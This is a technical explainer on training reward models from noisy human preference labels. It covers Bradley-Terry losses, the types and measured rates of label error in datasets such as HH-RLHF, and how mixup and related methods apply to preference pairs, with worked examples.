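# Learning from noisy preference labels: mixup, error models and voting

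## Preference labels, reward models and the ways labels go wrong

Preference learning trains a machine-learning system on comparisons. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot, or reads two replies from a chatbot, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the robot or chatbot to produce what the network scores highly. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can write a formula for it. Researchers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when working with language models and preference-based reinforcement learning in robotics and games.

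Many preference labels are wrong because annotators tire, misread the question, guess when two items look alike, or favor an answer because it is long. Some methods for handling these errors average training examples together, some include an explicit model of the errors in training, and others take votes among annotators or candidate reward functions. Each method handles certain patterns of error and fails on others, so anyone choosing among them, or judging a paper's claim of robustness, first has to know what kinds of errors the labels contain.

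### From a comparison to a reward model

A preference label y records an annotator's choice between two items, with y = 1 if they preferred the first and y = 0 if they preferred the second. In robot learning, the items are short segments of behaviour, each a sequence of states and actions. For a language model, they are two answers to the same prompt. Some collection schemes also let the annotator declare a tie, stored as 0.5, or skip the pair.

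A reward model assigns each item a score. For a robot segment, the network rates every time step and the ratings add up to the score. For chatbot answers, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, describe the usual construction: a language model with one extra linear layer on top, which outputs a single number. Subtracting the second item's score from the first's gives the reward margin Δ. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns that margin into the probability that the annotator prefers the first item:

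P(y = 1) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A margin of 0 means a coin toss, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 3 means 95.3%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To fit the network, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

L = −y log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(Δ))

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to the recorded choice. At Δ = 3, the loss is 0.049 for a label of 1 and 3.049 for a label of 0.

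The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some annotator error. If the true margin between two items is 1, it predicts that the annotator will pick the worse one 27% of the time. For clear pairs, with a true margin of 5, it predicts this less than 1% of the time. An annotator who accidentally picks the wrong item on one pair in twenty will make far more errors on clear pairs than the model predicts.

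Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the language model itself. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) use a margin equal to a constant times the difference between two log-ratios, one for each answer. Each log-ratio compares the answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under a fixed reference copy.

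PEBBLE, by Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), is an interactive system in which a simulated robot first explores without a teacher and then learns from a reward model fitted to a teacher's preference labels. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores all the robot's stored experience. Later work on false labels has used PEBBLE as its standard baseline.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for such systems that uses simulated annotators, programs that compare two segments by the true reward and make errors of a specified kind. The Mistake annotator flips each correct label with probability 0.1, Stoc draws its labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and Myopic gives more weight to the end of a segment than to the beginning.

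### Why false labels hurt

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has a simple form:

dL/dΔ = σ(Δ) − y

Suppose the first item in a pair really is better and the model already gives Δ = 3. A correct label gives a gradient of 0.953 − 1 = −0.047, which pushes the margin up slightly. A false label gives 0.953, which pushes it down about twenty times as strongly. The ratio is e^Δ, so at a margin of 5 one false label outweighs 148 correct ones. The labels that contradict the model most therefore have the largest effect on training, and once the model ranks the clear pairs correctly, most of those labels are false.

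If a share ε of the labels on clear pairs is false, the average slope is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε), which reaches zero where σ(Δ) = 1 − ε. However obvious the preference, the margin then settles at about 2.2 when ε = 0.1 and about 0.85 when ε = 0.3. These errors shrink the margins but do not reverse the ranking until ε passes one half. This holds when the model has too much data to memorise single pairs. A large network with only a few hundred labels can do worse, because it can fit each false label. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they learn the false labels, and Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use this observation in *RIME* to filter suspect labels.

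Accuracy alone can miss much of the damage that false labels do to a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of chat comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, after swapping a random share of the labels. With 10% swapped, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average margin between the two answers' scores had halved by 16% swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and by 33% for one with 2 billion. Wu then had each corrupted model pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. With 50% swapped, the model's picks were no better than random ones, as judged by a reward model trained on the unswapped labels, even though the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of candidates.

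Gao and colleagues measured how often a DPO-trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from. Below 30% false labels, adding ten percentage points of false labels lowered this win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% the same increase lowered it by twenty to thirty points.

The best-known figure for the effect of false labels comes from robotics and is now dated. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that PEBBLE's performance drops by 20% when 10% of the labels are false, and they credit B-Pref for the result. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues show their results as charts, over four tasks with ten runs each, and write only that PEBBLE and its rival often did poorly with teachers who give wrong labels. The 20% figure is therefore a later reading of those charts, and it describes one system from 2021. Lee and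 colleagues also tried softening the labels, from 1 to 0.95 and from 0 to 0.05, but gained little.

The harm from a given error rate also depends on the task. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated that their human annotators made mistakes 5 to 10% of the time. Errors at that rate did minor harm in most of the games they tried and serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

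### Four kinds of error

A false label contradicts the preference it should record, and the flip rate ε is the probability that a label is false. Two datasets can have the same average flip rate, such as 20%, but very different distributions of false labels across the pairs.

Uniform flips reverse each pair's label independently with the same probability. An annotator who occasionally presses the wrong key produces them, as does B-Pref's Mistake teacher. Cheng and colleagues tested with uniform flips because these flips had proved especially harmful in B-Pref, and much of the robotics literature on robustness has since done the same. In that literature, a claim that a method "tolerates 30% noise" often means only that it tolerates 30% uniform flips.

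People also make the most errors when two items are nearly equal. Wang and colleagues print a pair from HH-RLHF in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The average margin across ten reward models is 0.003, so either label would give little information about which answer is better. If the chance of error shrinks with the margin along the logistic curve, as it does for the Stoc teacher, the Bradley-Terry loss already accounts for the errors, and the remedy is to collect more labels. Real errors may be more concentrated among near-equal pairs than the logistic curve predicts.

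Studies appear to disagree on how much it matters that false labels are concentrated among close pairs. Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two kinds of noise that affect close pairs more often, and found no significant difference in harm at equal noise rates. Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact, which would not be expected from the gradient arithmetic above. The results probably differ because Wu's noise was more severe on close pairs. Under Gao and colleagues' noise, no pair has more than an even chance of a false label, so close pairs become uninformative at worst. Wu's swap makes every close pair's label false, so the model learns fine distinctions backwards.

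Errors can also depend on a visible feature. A hurried annotator may pick the longer answer regardless of its content, which makes the flip rate high on pairs where the worse answer is longer and low on all others. Because these errors are consistent, a reward model can learn the feature as though it were part of the preference. B-Pref's Myopic teacher behaves similarly, with time as the feature. In a 50-step clip, it gives the first step about 0.6% of the weight of the last. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) suggests a robotic case in which large swings in joint torque make a movement look unstable and mislead the person judging it. The paper also reports that a filter designed for uniform flips can fail badly on some errors of this type.

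A reward model can favor longer answers even when the annotators don't. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped at random. Labels swapped at that rate carry no information about which answer is better, and the model trained on them ordered answers partly by length.

Errors on close pairs and errors tied to a feature are both instance-dependent, meaning that their probability varies from pair to pair. Some corrections of the training loss use an estimate of this probability for each pair.

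Finally, some annotators are consistently reversed. Someone who misreads the instructions and marks the worse answer every time provides as much information as a perfect annotator, but with every label reversed. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) shows the effect of mostly reversed labels, though it concerns swapped training examples for a text-embedding model and not human votes. On the harder of two tests, the model scored 48.3% before training, 80.0% after training without swaps, 48.6% with half the examples swapped and 17.3% with nine-tenths swapped. At nine-tenths, the model had learned the opposite ordering fairly well. In practice, reversed annotators are more likely to be a minority. If one annotator in ten is reversed and each labels the same number of pairs, the dataset has a flip rate of 10%, and it can be distinguished from one with uniform flips only by knowing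 which annotator gave each label.

### Disagreement without error

All of this assumes a true preference that the label should have recorded. Xie and colleagues make the assumption explicit by positing one reward function that captures what the person wants and calling a label false when it contradicts that function's ordering. When several people give labels, there may be no such function. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, point out that annotators of robot behaviour apply different criteria, such as smoothness or efficiency. If one prefers a graceful gait and another a fast one, neither label is false. A flip rate is meaningless for such a pair, and a single reward model trained on both labels averages their standards into one that nobody holds. Wu cites earlier work that found diverging preferences with systematic causes in over 30% of examples.

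Yuan and colleagues list a separate problem, which is that an annotator may label the same pair differently on different days. In an experiment by Wu, fifty online participants chose between chatbot answers and then had to justify their choices. On some trials, the page displayed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials, and some went on to praise the answer they had rejected. The participants made their original choices freely, so this does not make those choices false, but it does suggest that for some pairs people have only a weak preference for the label to record.

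### How noisy the datasets are

Published noise rates for preference labels range from 5% to 60%, partly because they measure different things. Some papers report how often two groups of people agree. Others report how often labels contradict an expert, a programmed reward or another model, and these contradictions are not necessarily errors.

Labels from models are not obviously cleaner than labels from people. In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that reads images and text, to compare clips of a robot arm, and found that up to 40% of its labels were wrong. The most extreme figures come from two sets of human labels for a task in the Adroit benchmark, in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other contradict the task's programmed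 reward.

| Data | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (chat) | 63% agreement | Anthropic's researchers against its crowd workers | Wang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF (chat) | 56.1% agreement | 50 online participants against the existing labels | Wu |
| HH-RLHF (chat) | about 25% of pairs | ten reward models, on average, score the rejected answer higher | Wang and colleagues |
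| OpenAI's instruction-following data | 72.6% agreement | annotators against one another | Wang and colleagues |
| MT-Bench (chat questions) | 19–37% noise | crowd workers' choices against a reference such as experts | Gao and colleagues |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 21.3–27% noise | reward models' choices against a reference | Gao and colleagues |
| Atari games | 5–10% mistakes | human annotators' mislabelling | Ibarz and colleagues |
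| Robot arm | up to 40% noise | labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash | Huang and colleagues |
| Adroit pen tasks | 55% and 60% | human labels that contradict the programmed reward | *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* |

The Adroit figures are worse than chance, which careless labelling alone is unlikely to cause. Either many annotators gave reversed labels, or they judged the movements by something other than the programmed reward, and we can't tell which from the rate.

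The 25% figure for HH-RLHF should also be treated with caution, because Wang and colleagues trained the ten reward models on the same labels they were checking. Some of the suspect labels are plainly wrong. In one pair, the user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the label favours the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The team had GPT-4 relabel a validation set, and it agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but its agreement falls steeply enough with the margin to suggest that many of the negative-margin labels are false.

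Software bugs also produce false labels. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and people found the bug only months after release, when they inspected the data by hand.

The same percentage of artificial noise can mean different things in different papers. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), "50% noise" means that half the training labels are arbitrary. If half of the labels in a yes-or-no dataset are replaced with coin tosses, about half of the replacements are correct by chance, so only about 25% of the labels are flipped. In another paper, "50% noise" may mean that half the labels are false, which destroys all the information in them.

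### Estimating the flip rate from agreement

Most teams have no true labels to check against, but many have two annotators' labels for the same pairs. If each annotator errs independently with probability ε, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Solving for the smaller root gives

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 65% gives a flip rate ε of about 0.23, and the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's annotators would give 0.16. When ε is below one half, the disagreement rate is higher than the flip rate, because an error by either person alone causes a disagreement. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a realistic disagreement rate of about 25% among human labellers alongside experiments with 10% label error. By this formula, that disagreement rate corresponds to a flip rate of about 15%.

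The estimate holds only if errors are independent and occur at one common rate. Otherwise, it is off in predictable directions. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement rate between researchers and crowd workers. It implies an error rate ε of about 0.25 if both groups err equally often, but a crowd-worker error rate of 0.37 if the researchers are always right.

When some pairs are harder to judge than others, the labels look cleaner than they are. If annotators never err on 70% of pairs and guess at random on the rest, the true average flip rate is 0.15, but agreement is 85% and the formula gives 0.08. Shared bias is worse, because two annotators who always pick the longer answer agree on every pair, and the formula gives zero however many of their labels are wrong. Real differences in taste make the labels look noisier than they are, since they lower agreement without any error.

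The equation has a second root, 1 − ε, so agreement of 65% fits a flip rate of 0.77 as well as one of 0.23. We also can't tell from the agreement rate how errors are distributed across annotators. If 23% of annotators always picked the wrong response and the rest never did, two annotators drawn at random would agree about 65% of the time, just as they would if everyone erred on 23% of pairs. Checking each annotator against a small set of pairs with trustworthy labels would settle both questions.

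### Distributional assumptions and worst-case bounds

A method can make two kinds of assumption about false labels. A distributional assumption describes how errors arise, for example that each label is false with probability 0.2, independently of the pair. A worst-case bound limits how many labels may be false, say two in any batch of ten, whichever they are and whatever the cause. The bound therefore covers an annotator who deliberately falsifies the two most damaging pairs. The distributional assumption does not cover this case, but it provides an error rate that a training loss can correct for.

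An average rate of false labels does not cap the number in each batch. If labels are false independently with probability 0.2, a batch of ten will contain more than two false ones 32% of the time, so a developer who turns that average rate into a limit of two per batch will often see the limit exceeded.

In this literature, a method described as assumption-free is usually free only of distributional assumptions. Xie and colleagues state that their method, a form of conservative voting over candidate reward functions, needs "no prior distribution assumptions" about correct or false preferences. The claim is accurate in that sense, but the user must still choose a conservativeness level γ, the largest share of false labels the method allows for in a batch. A user who sets γ too low has made a false assumption about the labels. Even with a correct γ, the method assumes that every pair has a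 true label, so it gives no protection where annotators want different things.

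## How to train on mixed preference pairs

A developer can use mixup without estimating a flip rate or setting a limit on the number of false labels. Mixup changes only the training examples. The network learns from weighted averages of two examples, and their labels are averaged with the same weights. The technique comes from image classification and is harder to apply to preference data, because the developer must decide which item of one pair to average with which item of the other, and text has no obvious average.

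### Mixup in image classification

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed the method because large networks tend to memorise their training data. They draw two examples at random, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1. The network then trains on

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here x is an image, stored as an array of pixel values, and y is a list with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. With λ = 0.7, mixup blends a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog into one image labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. The mixing weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric about one half. A small α mostly gives values near 0 or 1, α = 1 makes all values equally likely, and a large α gives values near one half. As α approaches zero, mixup approaches ordinary training.

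The paper's experiment on wrong labels used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the training labels with random ones, left the test labels intact, and trained the same network for 200 passes through the data. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and was then the standard defence against wrong labels. For the best setting of each method, the table gives the lowest test error during training, then the test error at the end, both in percent.

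| Labels replaced | Ordinary training | Dropout | Mixup | Mixup and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.7, then 16.6 | 8.8, then 10.4 | 5.9, then 6.4 | 6.2, then 6.2 |
| 50% | 18.8, then 44.6 | 14.1, then 15.5 | 11.3, then 12.7 | 10.9, then 10.9 |
| 80% | 36.5, then 73.9 | 30.9, then 35.1 | 25.3, then 30.9 | 24.0, then 24.8 |

Most of the damage in ordinary training came late, as the network memorised the random labels. When half the labels were replaced with random ones, the network reproduced more than 99% of the random labels by the end of training, whereas the mixup network's predictions differed from 86% of them.

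These numbers don't apply to preferences at the same percentages of replaced labels. When 80% of image labels are replaced with labels spread evenly over ten classes, an image still has its true label 28% of the time and each wrong label only 8% of the time. Replacing 80% of preference labels with coin tosses leaves 60% correct and 40% false.

### The same steps for preferences

A preference example has two inputs and one label, so mixing takes one more average than it does for images:

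1. Draw two labelled pairs, (A₁, B₁, y₁) and (A₂, B₂, y₂).
2. Draw λ from Beta(α, α).
3. Average the first items: Ã = λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂.
4. Average the second items: B̃ = λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂.
5. Average the labels: ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.
6. Score Ã and B̃ with the reward model, subtract to get the margin Δ̃, and minimise the usual cross-entropy with ỹ as the label.

For robot segments, steps 3 and 4 average the two clips one time step at a time, so the clips must be equally long.

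The loss needs no change, because cross-entropy accepts fractional labels. B-Pref used them for ties, with an Equal annotator that labels equally good segments 0.5. Lee and colleagues found this more useful than forcing a strict choice on hard tasks such as Quadruped. Unlike a tie label, a mixed label of 0.5 may not mean that the segments are equally good, since it can result from λ being 0.5.

The slope of the loss is σ(Δ̃) − ỹ, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the mixed label. For ỹ = 0.7, the minimum is at a margin of 0.85, where the loss is still 0.61. Training loss therefore stays well above zero even when a mixup run is training well, and a developer who stops training at a fixed loss has to choose a new threshold.

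Suppose two numbers describe each clip of a walking robot, the distance it covers and how much it wobbles. The reward model currently scores a clip as distance minus wobble, and this happens to match what the annotator wants. The annotator labels the first pair correctly and the second one falsely. Mixing them with λ = 0.7 gives the last row:

| | First item | Second item | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
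| Pair 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 | 1, correct |
| Pair 2 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0, false |
| Mixture | (3.7, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.7) | 3.4 | 0.7 |

If pair 2 had been labeled correctly, the mixture's label would have been 1. The model gives the first mixed item a probability of σ(3.4) = 0.968, so the slope is 0.968 − 0.7 = 0.268 and training lowers the margin.

This reward model is linear, so the mixture's margin is 0.7 times the margin of pair 1 plus 0.3 times the margin of pair 2, and the push divides in the same proportions. Pair 2 receives a downward push of 0.080, about one eleventh of the 0.881 its false label would have produced without mixing. But pair 1, whose label is correct, receives a downward push of 0.187, where ordinary training would have given it an upward push of 0.018. Mixing has weakened the false label's effect on pair 2 and spread some of it to pair 1.

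A false label on its own drives the margin down without limit, but the mixture stops lowering it at 0.85, where the better item still ranks first. A draw of λ = 0.3 would have given the false label the larger share, and the margin would have fallen to −0.85, where the ranking is wrong. Whether such effects help on balance depends on how the errors arise.

### Which item to average with which

Many preference datasets, especially for language models, don't store a label at all. They store the preferred answer first and the rejected one second, and the training code treats every label as 1. Mixing two such records gives

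ỹ = λ · 1 + (1 − λ) · 1 = 1

for every λ. A developer who adds mixup to this code will average the items but never soften a label, and nothing in the output will show that half the method is missing.

In this format, a false label appears as two items in the wrong order. Pair 2 from the example becomes (1, 1) followed by (3, 1), with a label of 1. Mixing it with pair 1 at λ = 0.7 now gives a first item of (3.1, 1.0), a second item of (1.6, 1.7), a margin of 2.2 and a label of 1. The slope is 0.900 − 1 = −0.100, so training increases this margin. A training step on this mixture strengthens both the model's reward for distance and its penalty for wobble. A step on the earlier mixture weakens both, even though it uses the same two judgements, the same false label and the same λ.

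Ordinary training doesn't have this problem. Swapping the items of a pair reverses the sign of the margin, and replacing y with 1 − y compensates exactly, because σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ). Image classification doesn't have it either, because each example has only one input.

The usual fix is to swap the two items in each pair with probability one half and flip the label whenever they are swapped. Half the mixtures will then combine a 1 with a 0 and get a soft label. This proportion is the same whether the original labels are all correct or all wrong, so a soft label is not evidence that one of the two pairs is mislabeled.

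An image experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the soft labels matter. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, test error was 5.53% with ordinary training, 4.24% when mixing random images from all classes, and 5.23% when mixing only images from the same class. Ordinary training reached 5.18% with a stronger penalty on large weights, so mixing within a class gained nothing over a well-tuned baseline. Storing the preferred item first in each pair resembles mixing within a class, because both inputs to every average carry the same label. The comparison is loose, though, because a false preference label still changes the mixture by putting the worse item in the first slot.

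Random order restores the soft labels but makes each mixture partly arbitrary. When a pair of running clips is mixed with a pair of jumping clips, there is no reason to match the first runner with the first jumper rather than the second. A developer can draw a new order on every pass through the data, so that the reward model trains on both combinations over time. Another option is to average the loss over both combinations, which removes the dependence on order but requires scoring twice as many mixed items.

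### The value of α

The distribution of λ varies widely over the values of α in common use. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of draws give one example a share below 10%, so most mixtures are close to an original. At α = 1, a fifth of draws do. At α = 8, about 90% of draws fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and at α = 32, about 90% fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues used different values of α for different problems. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy, while large values made the network fit the data too loosely. On CIFAR-10, they used α = 1 with the original labels, but when some labels were replaced, mixup gave its best results at α = 8 and α = 32. With 20% of labels replaced, strong mixing left the network with a training error of 2.27% on the remaining correct labels, compared with 0.05% for ordinary training.

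The effect of mixup also depends on the size of the network. On a set of spoken commands, mixup at α = 0.2 reduced the test error of a larger network from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of a smaller one from 10.3% to 11.3%. Reward models for simulated robots are often small networks trained on a few hundred labels, so an α of 8 or 32, as in the image experiments, is a risky default for them.

It is safer to compare several values of α on held-out preference pairs, though those labels contain errors too. If each label is flipped with the same probability ε, a model that is right on a share p of pairs will agree with the noisy labels on a share ε + (1 − 2ε)p. At ε = 0.2, models that are right on 80% and 90% of pairs will agree with the labels on 68% and 74%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from ten points to six and takes more pairs to detect. If annotators favor long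 answers, the held-out labels share that bias, and the comparison may select the value of α whose model learned it best.

### Raw inputs, embeddings or margins

Averaging raw inputs is closest to the original method and works best for quantities that have a sensible midpoint, as joint positions and motor forces usually do. Angles may not. For example, headings of 179° and −179° average to 0°, which points the opposite way. Differences in timing also cause problems. If two clips show a robot walking at the same pace but half a stride out of step, averaging them at λ = 0.5 gives legs that barely move, and the reward model learns to attach a label about walking to a robot that is nearly standing still. The mixed clip needn't be physically possible, since the reward model only has to score it, but some of the training then goes to inputs that the robot may never produce.

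The alternative is to let the network process both items and then average its internal representations, or embeddings. Zhang and colleagues tried this at five depths of their image network. Ordinary training gave an error of 5.53%, and mixing the raw images lowered it to 4.24%. Mixing at the two earliest layers gave 4.44% and 4.56%, while mixing at the three later layers gave between 5.39% and 5.95%, about as bad as ordinary training. In this test of one network on one dataset, the gain depended on mixing near the input.

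A developer can also average the reward margins themselves:

Δ̃ = λΔ₁ + (1 − λ)Δ₂

Averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the last layer's embeddings and scoring the average when the score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, as it is in the usual reward model for chatbots. The two methods differ only when nonlinear layers follow the point of mixing.

Averaging margins creates no new inputs, so it doesn't directly train the network's behaviour between two clips. It only ties two training pairs together, so that the combined label moves each pair's margin in proportion to its share, λ or 1 − λ, as in the linear example above. The method takes almost no extra compute and works for any kind of item, but a developer shouldn't expect Zhang and colleagues' results from it, because most of their experiments changed the network's inputs.

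### Keeping or dropping the original pairs

In Zhang and colleagues' code, the network trains only on mixtures, except in the speech experiment, where it trains on the original examples for the first five of thirty passes because this sped up early learning.

Training only on mixtures can move the solution away from the one that fits the original data best. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example with two input values, −1 and 1. A quarter of the labels are positive at −1 and three quarters at 1, and the model predicts a positive label with probability σ(b + wx). Ordinary training sets b = 0 and w = log 3 ≈ 1.099, which matches both frequencies exactly. With α = 1, the mixup loss has a positive slope in w at that point, so its optimum lies at a smaller w. If both input values are equally common, the optimum is w ≈ 1.087, which lowers the predicted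 probability at x = 1 only slightly, from 75% to 74.8%.

Shifts can be larger in other settings. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimise the error on the original examples, even with a very flexible classifier. It also proves that mixup does minimise this error under mild conditions on the data. When preference labels are noisy, fitting the original examples perfectly would mean fitting the false labels too, so some loss of fit is intended.

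Adding mixtures to the original pairs avoids most of this shift but keeps every false label in the data at full weight. In the worked example, training on pair 2 would again lower its own margin with a slope of 0.881, and the mixture would lower it further with a smaller slope. Training on the original pairs first and then switching to mixtures is a reasonable compromise, since memorisation comes late in training.

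Neither choice adds information. Five hundred labelled pairs allow 124,750 different pairings, each with any number of mixing weights, but they all come from the same 500 judgements.

### Mixing corrupted preferences

The main application of mixup to preference-based reinforcement learning is "Mixing corrupted preferences" (MCP), which Heo and colleagues published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2025. According to Xie and colleagues, MCP augments the data with linear combinations of preferences and has the advantage of requiring no additional training, unlike the filter in RIME.

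Xie and colleagues also object that false preferences can spread through the mixtures and make learning worse. The worked example shows how this can happen, since the correctly labelled pair was pushed in the wrong direction. But the false label's push on its own pair also became much weaker, which their objection leaves out. They identify a real harm but don't show that it outweighs the benefit.

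*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses MCP as a baseline and describes it as augmentation that reduces the effect of corrupted labels. According to the paper, MCP is meant to handle errors in individual comparisons, not annotators who reverse every label. This limit follows from the arithmetic of mixing. If every label in a dataset is reversed, every mixed label changes from ỹ to 1 − ỹ, and the model learns the opposite ranking, as it would without mixing.

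The phrase "linear combinations of preferences" fits several of the designs above. Neither description specifies MCP's distribution for λ, how it orders the items, what it averages, whether it keeps the original pairs, or how well it performed in Heo and colleagues' own experiments. These details belong in any comparison with MCP, because two programs that both fit the description can update a reward model in opposite directions on the same data.

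### Averaging text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an arbitrary identifying number. If "cat" is token 100 and "run" is token 300, their average is token 200, which may have nothing to do with either word.

Replacing each token with its embedding, the list of numbers that the model's first layer assigns to it, makes the average computable but not obviously meaningful. The tenth token of one answer has no particular relation to the tenth token of another, so averaging by position can blend a verb with a comma. Answers also differ in length, and if one has 40 tokens and the other 200, the last 160 positions mix real text with padding. The two pairs usually come from different prompts too, so the average might combine a recipe with a legal explanation and answer neither question.

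Mixing answers poses another problem for DPO because its margin depends on the probability the language model assigns to each answer. A blend of two answers is not a sequence of tokens, so the model assigns it no probability in the ordinary sense.

These problems disappear if the model processes each complete answer with its own prompt before any averaging. A reward model can then average the final embeddings of the two preferred answers and, separately, those of the two rejected ones. If the only layer on top is linear, this is the same as averaging the margins. DPO can average the margins directly, because each margin is a single number once the model has computed the probabilities.

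The ordering problem also applies here, since DPO code normally stores the preferred answer first. Before mixing, the code has to reverse the sign of a random half of the margins and set their labels to 0. This version may also not help much. Final embeddings correspond to the deepest layers in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, where mixing gave little or no improvement, although language models may behave differently from image classifiers.

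### Methods with similar names

Several recent methods for preference data have "mix" in their names but don't average labelled examples. MixDPO, from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is the easiest to mistake for mixup because it is meant for ambiguous preference pairs. It sorts pairs by the difference between two quality ratings that come with the data. It first applies the DPO loss to pairs with a large difference, then trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer on pairs with a small one. In UltraFeedback, a threshold of 0.5 puts 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs in the small-difference group. The weight in MixDPO's formula looks like mixup's λ but is always 0 or 1, so each pair gets one loss or the other and is never combined with another pair.

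False labels also have a different effect in MixDPO. For a close pair, MixDPO drops the comparison and trains only on the answer marked as preferred. If that label is false, the model learns to imitate the slightly worse answer, but it no longer learns to rank the better answer below it.

SIMPLEMIX, by Li and Khashabi, trains a model on a mix of its own answers and answers from elsewhere. Mixing Preference Optimization, the method in *MPO*, combines language models, each already trained for a single objective.

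Preference mixup uses the same λ to interpolate both the items, or their margins, and the labels that annotators gave them. The her_mix method in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also interpolates, using (1 − λ)w₁ + λw₂ with λ fixed at 0.25. However, the paper uses "preference" to mean a list of weights on competing goals, such as speed and energy use, so her_mix averages two of these lists and involves no comparisons by annotators.

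## What mixing assumes about label errors

Mixup needs no estimate of the label errors, but whether it helps against false labels still depends on how those labels arise. It also depends on whether correct labels change linearly between inputs. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption, but it often doesn't hold for preferences.

### The expected mixed label

Let y* be the correct label of a pair and y the recorded one. With uniform flips, y equals y* with probability 1 − ε and 1 − y* with probability ε, so its average value is

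E[y] = (1 − ε)y* + ε(1 − y*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)y*

A mixed label is a weighted average of two such labels, and the weights sum to one, so the same formula holds for the mixture:

E[ỹ] = ε + (1 − 2ε)ỹ*

Here ỹ* is the mixed label that two correct labels would give. At ε = 0.2, a clean mixed label of 1 becomes 0.8 on average, 0.7 becomes 0.62, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. The distance from one half shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, but the average label stays on the correct side of one half as long as ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.5 every mixed label averages 0.5, and above that the labels favour the wrong item on average.

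Ordinary training is the case λ = 1, and the formula is the same. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so a network with unlimited data fits the average label with or without mixing. Mixing therefore doesn't correct for flips, and any gain must come from the data being finite. High flip rates also still require many more labels. The number needed to find the direction of a preference with a given confidence is proportional to ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)², which is 13.5 times larger at ε = 0.4 than at ε = 0.2.

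Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, also study the finite case, for ordinary losses such as DPO. They analyze only a limited number of training steps, because people rarely train language models to convergence. They describe how performance on new pairs declines as the noise rate rises, for a given number of samples.

### Less noise per example, and less signal

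With uniform flips, a recorded label varies around its average with variance ε(1 − ε), or 0.16 at ε = 0.2. If the errors in the two labels are independent, the variance of the mixed label is

Var(ỹ) = [λ² + (1 − λ)²] · ε(1 − ε)

The bracket equals 1 when one example has all the weight and 0.5 when the two share it equally. Its average over a Beta(α, α) distribution is (α + 1)/(2α + 1), which is 0.86 for α = 0.2, 0.67 for α = 1 and 0.53 for α = 8. With α = 1 and ε = 0.2, mixing lowers the noise variance from 0.16 to about 0.107.

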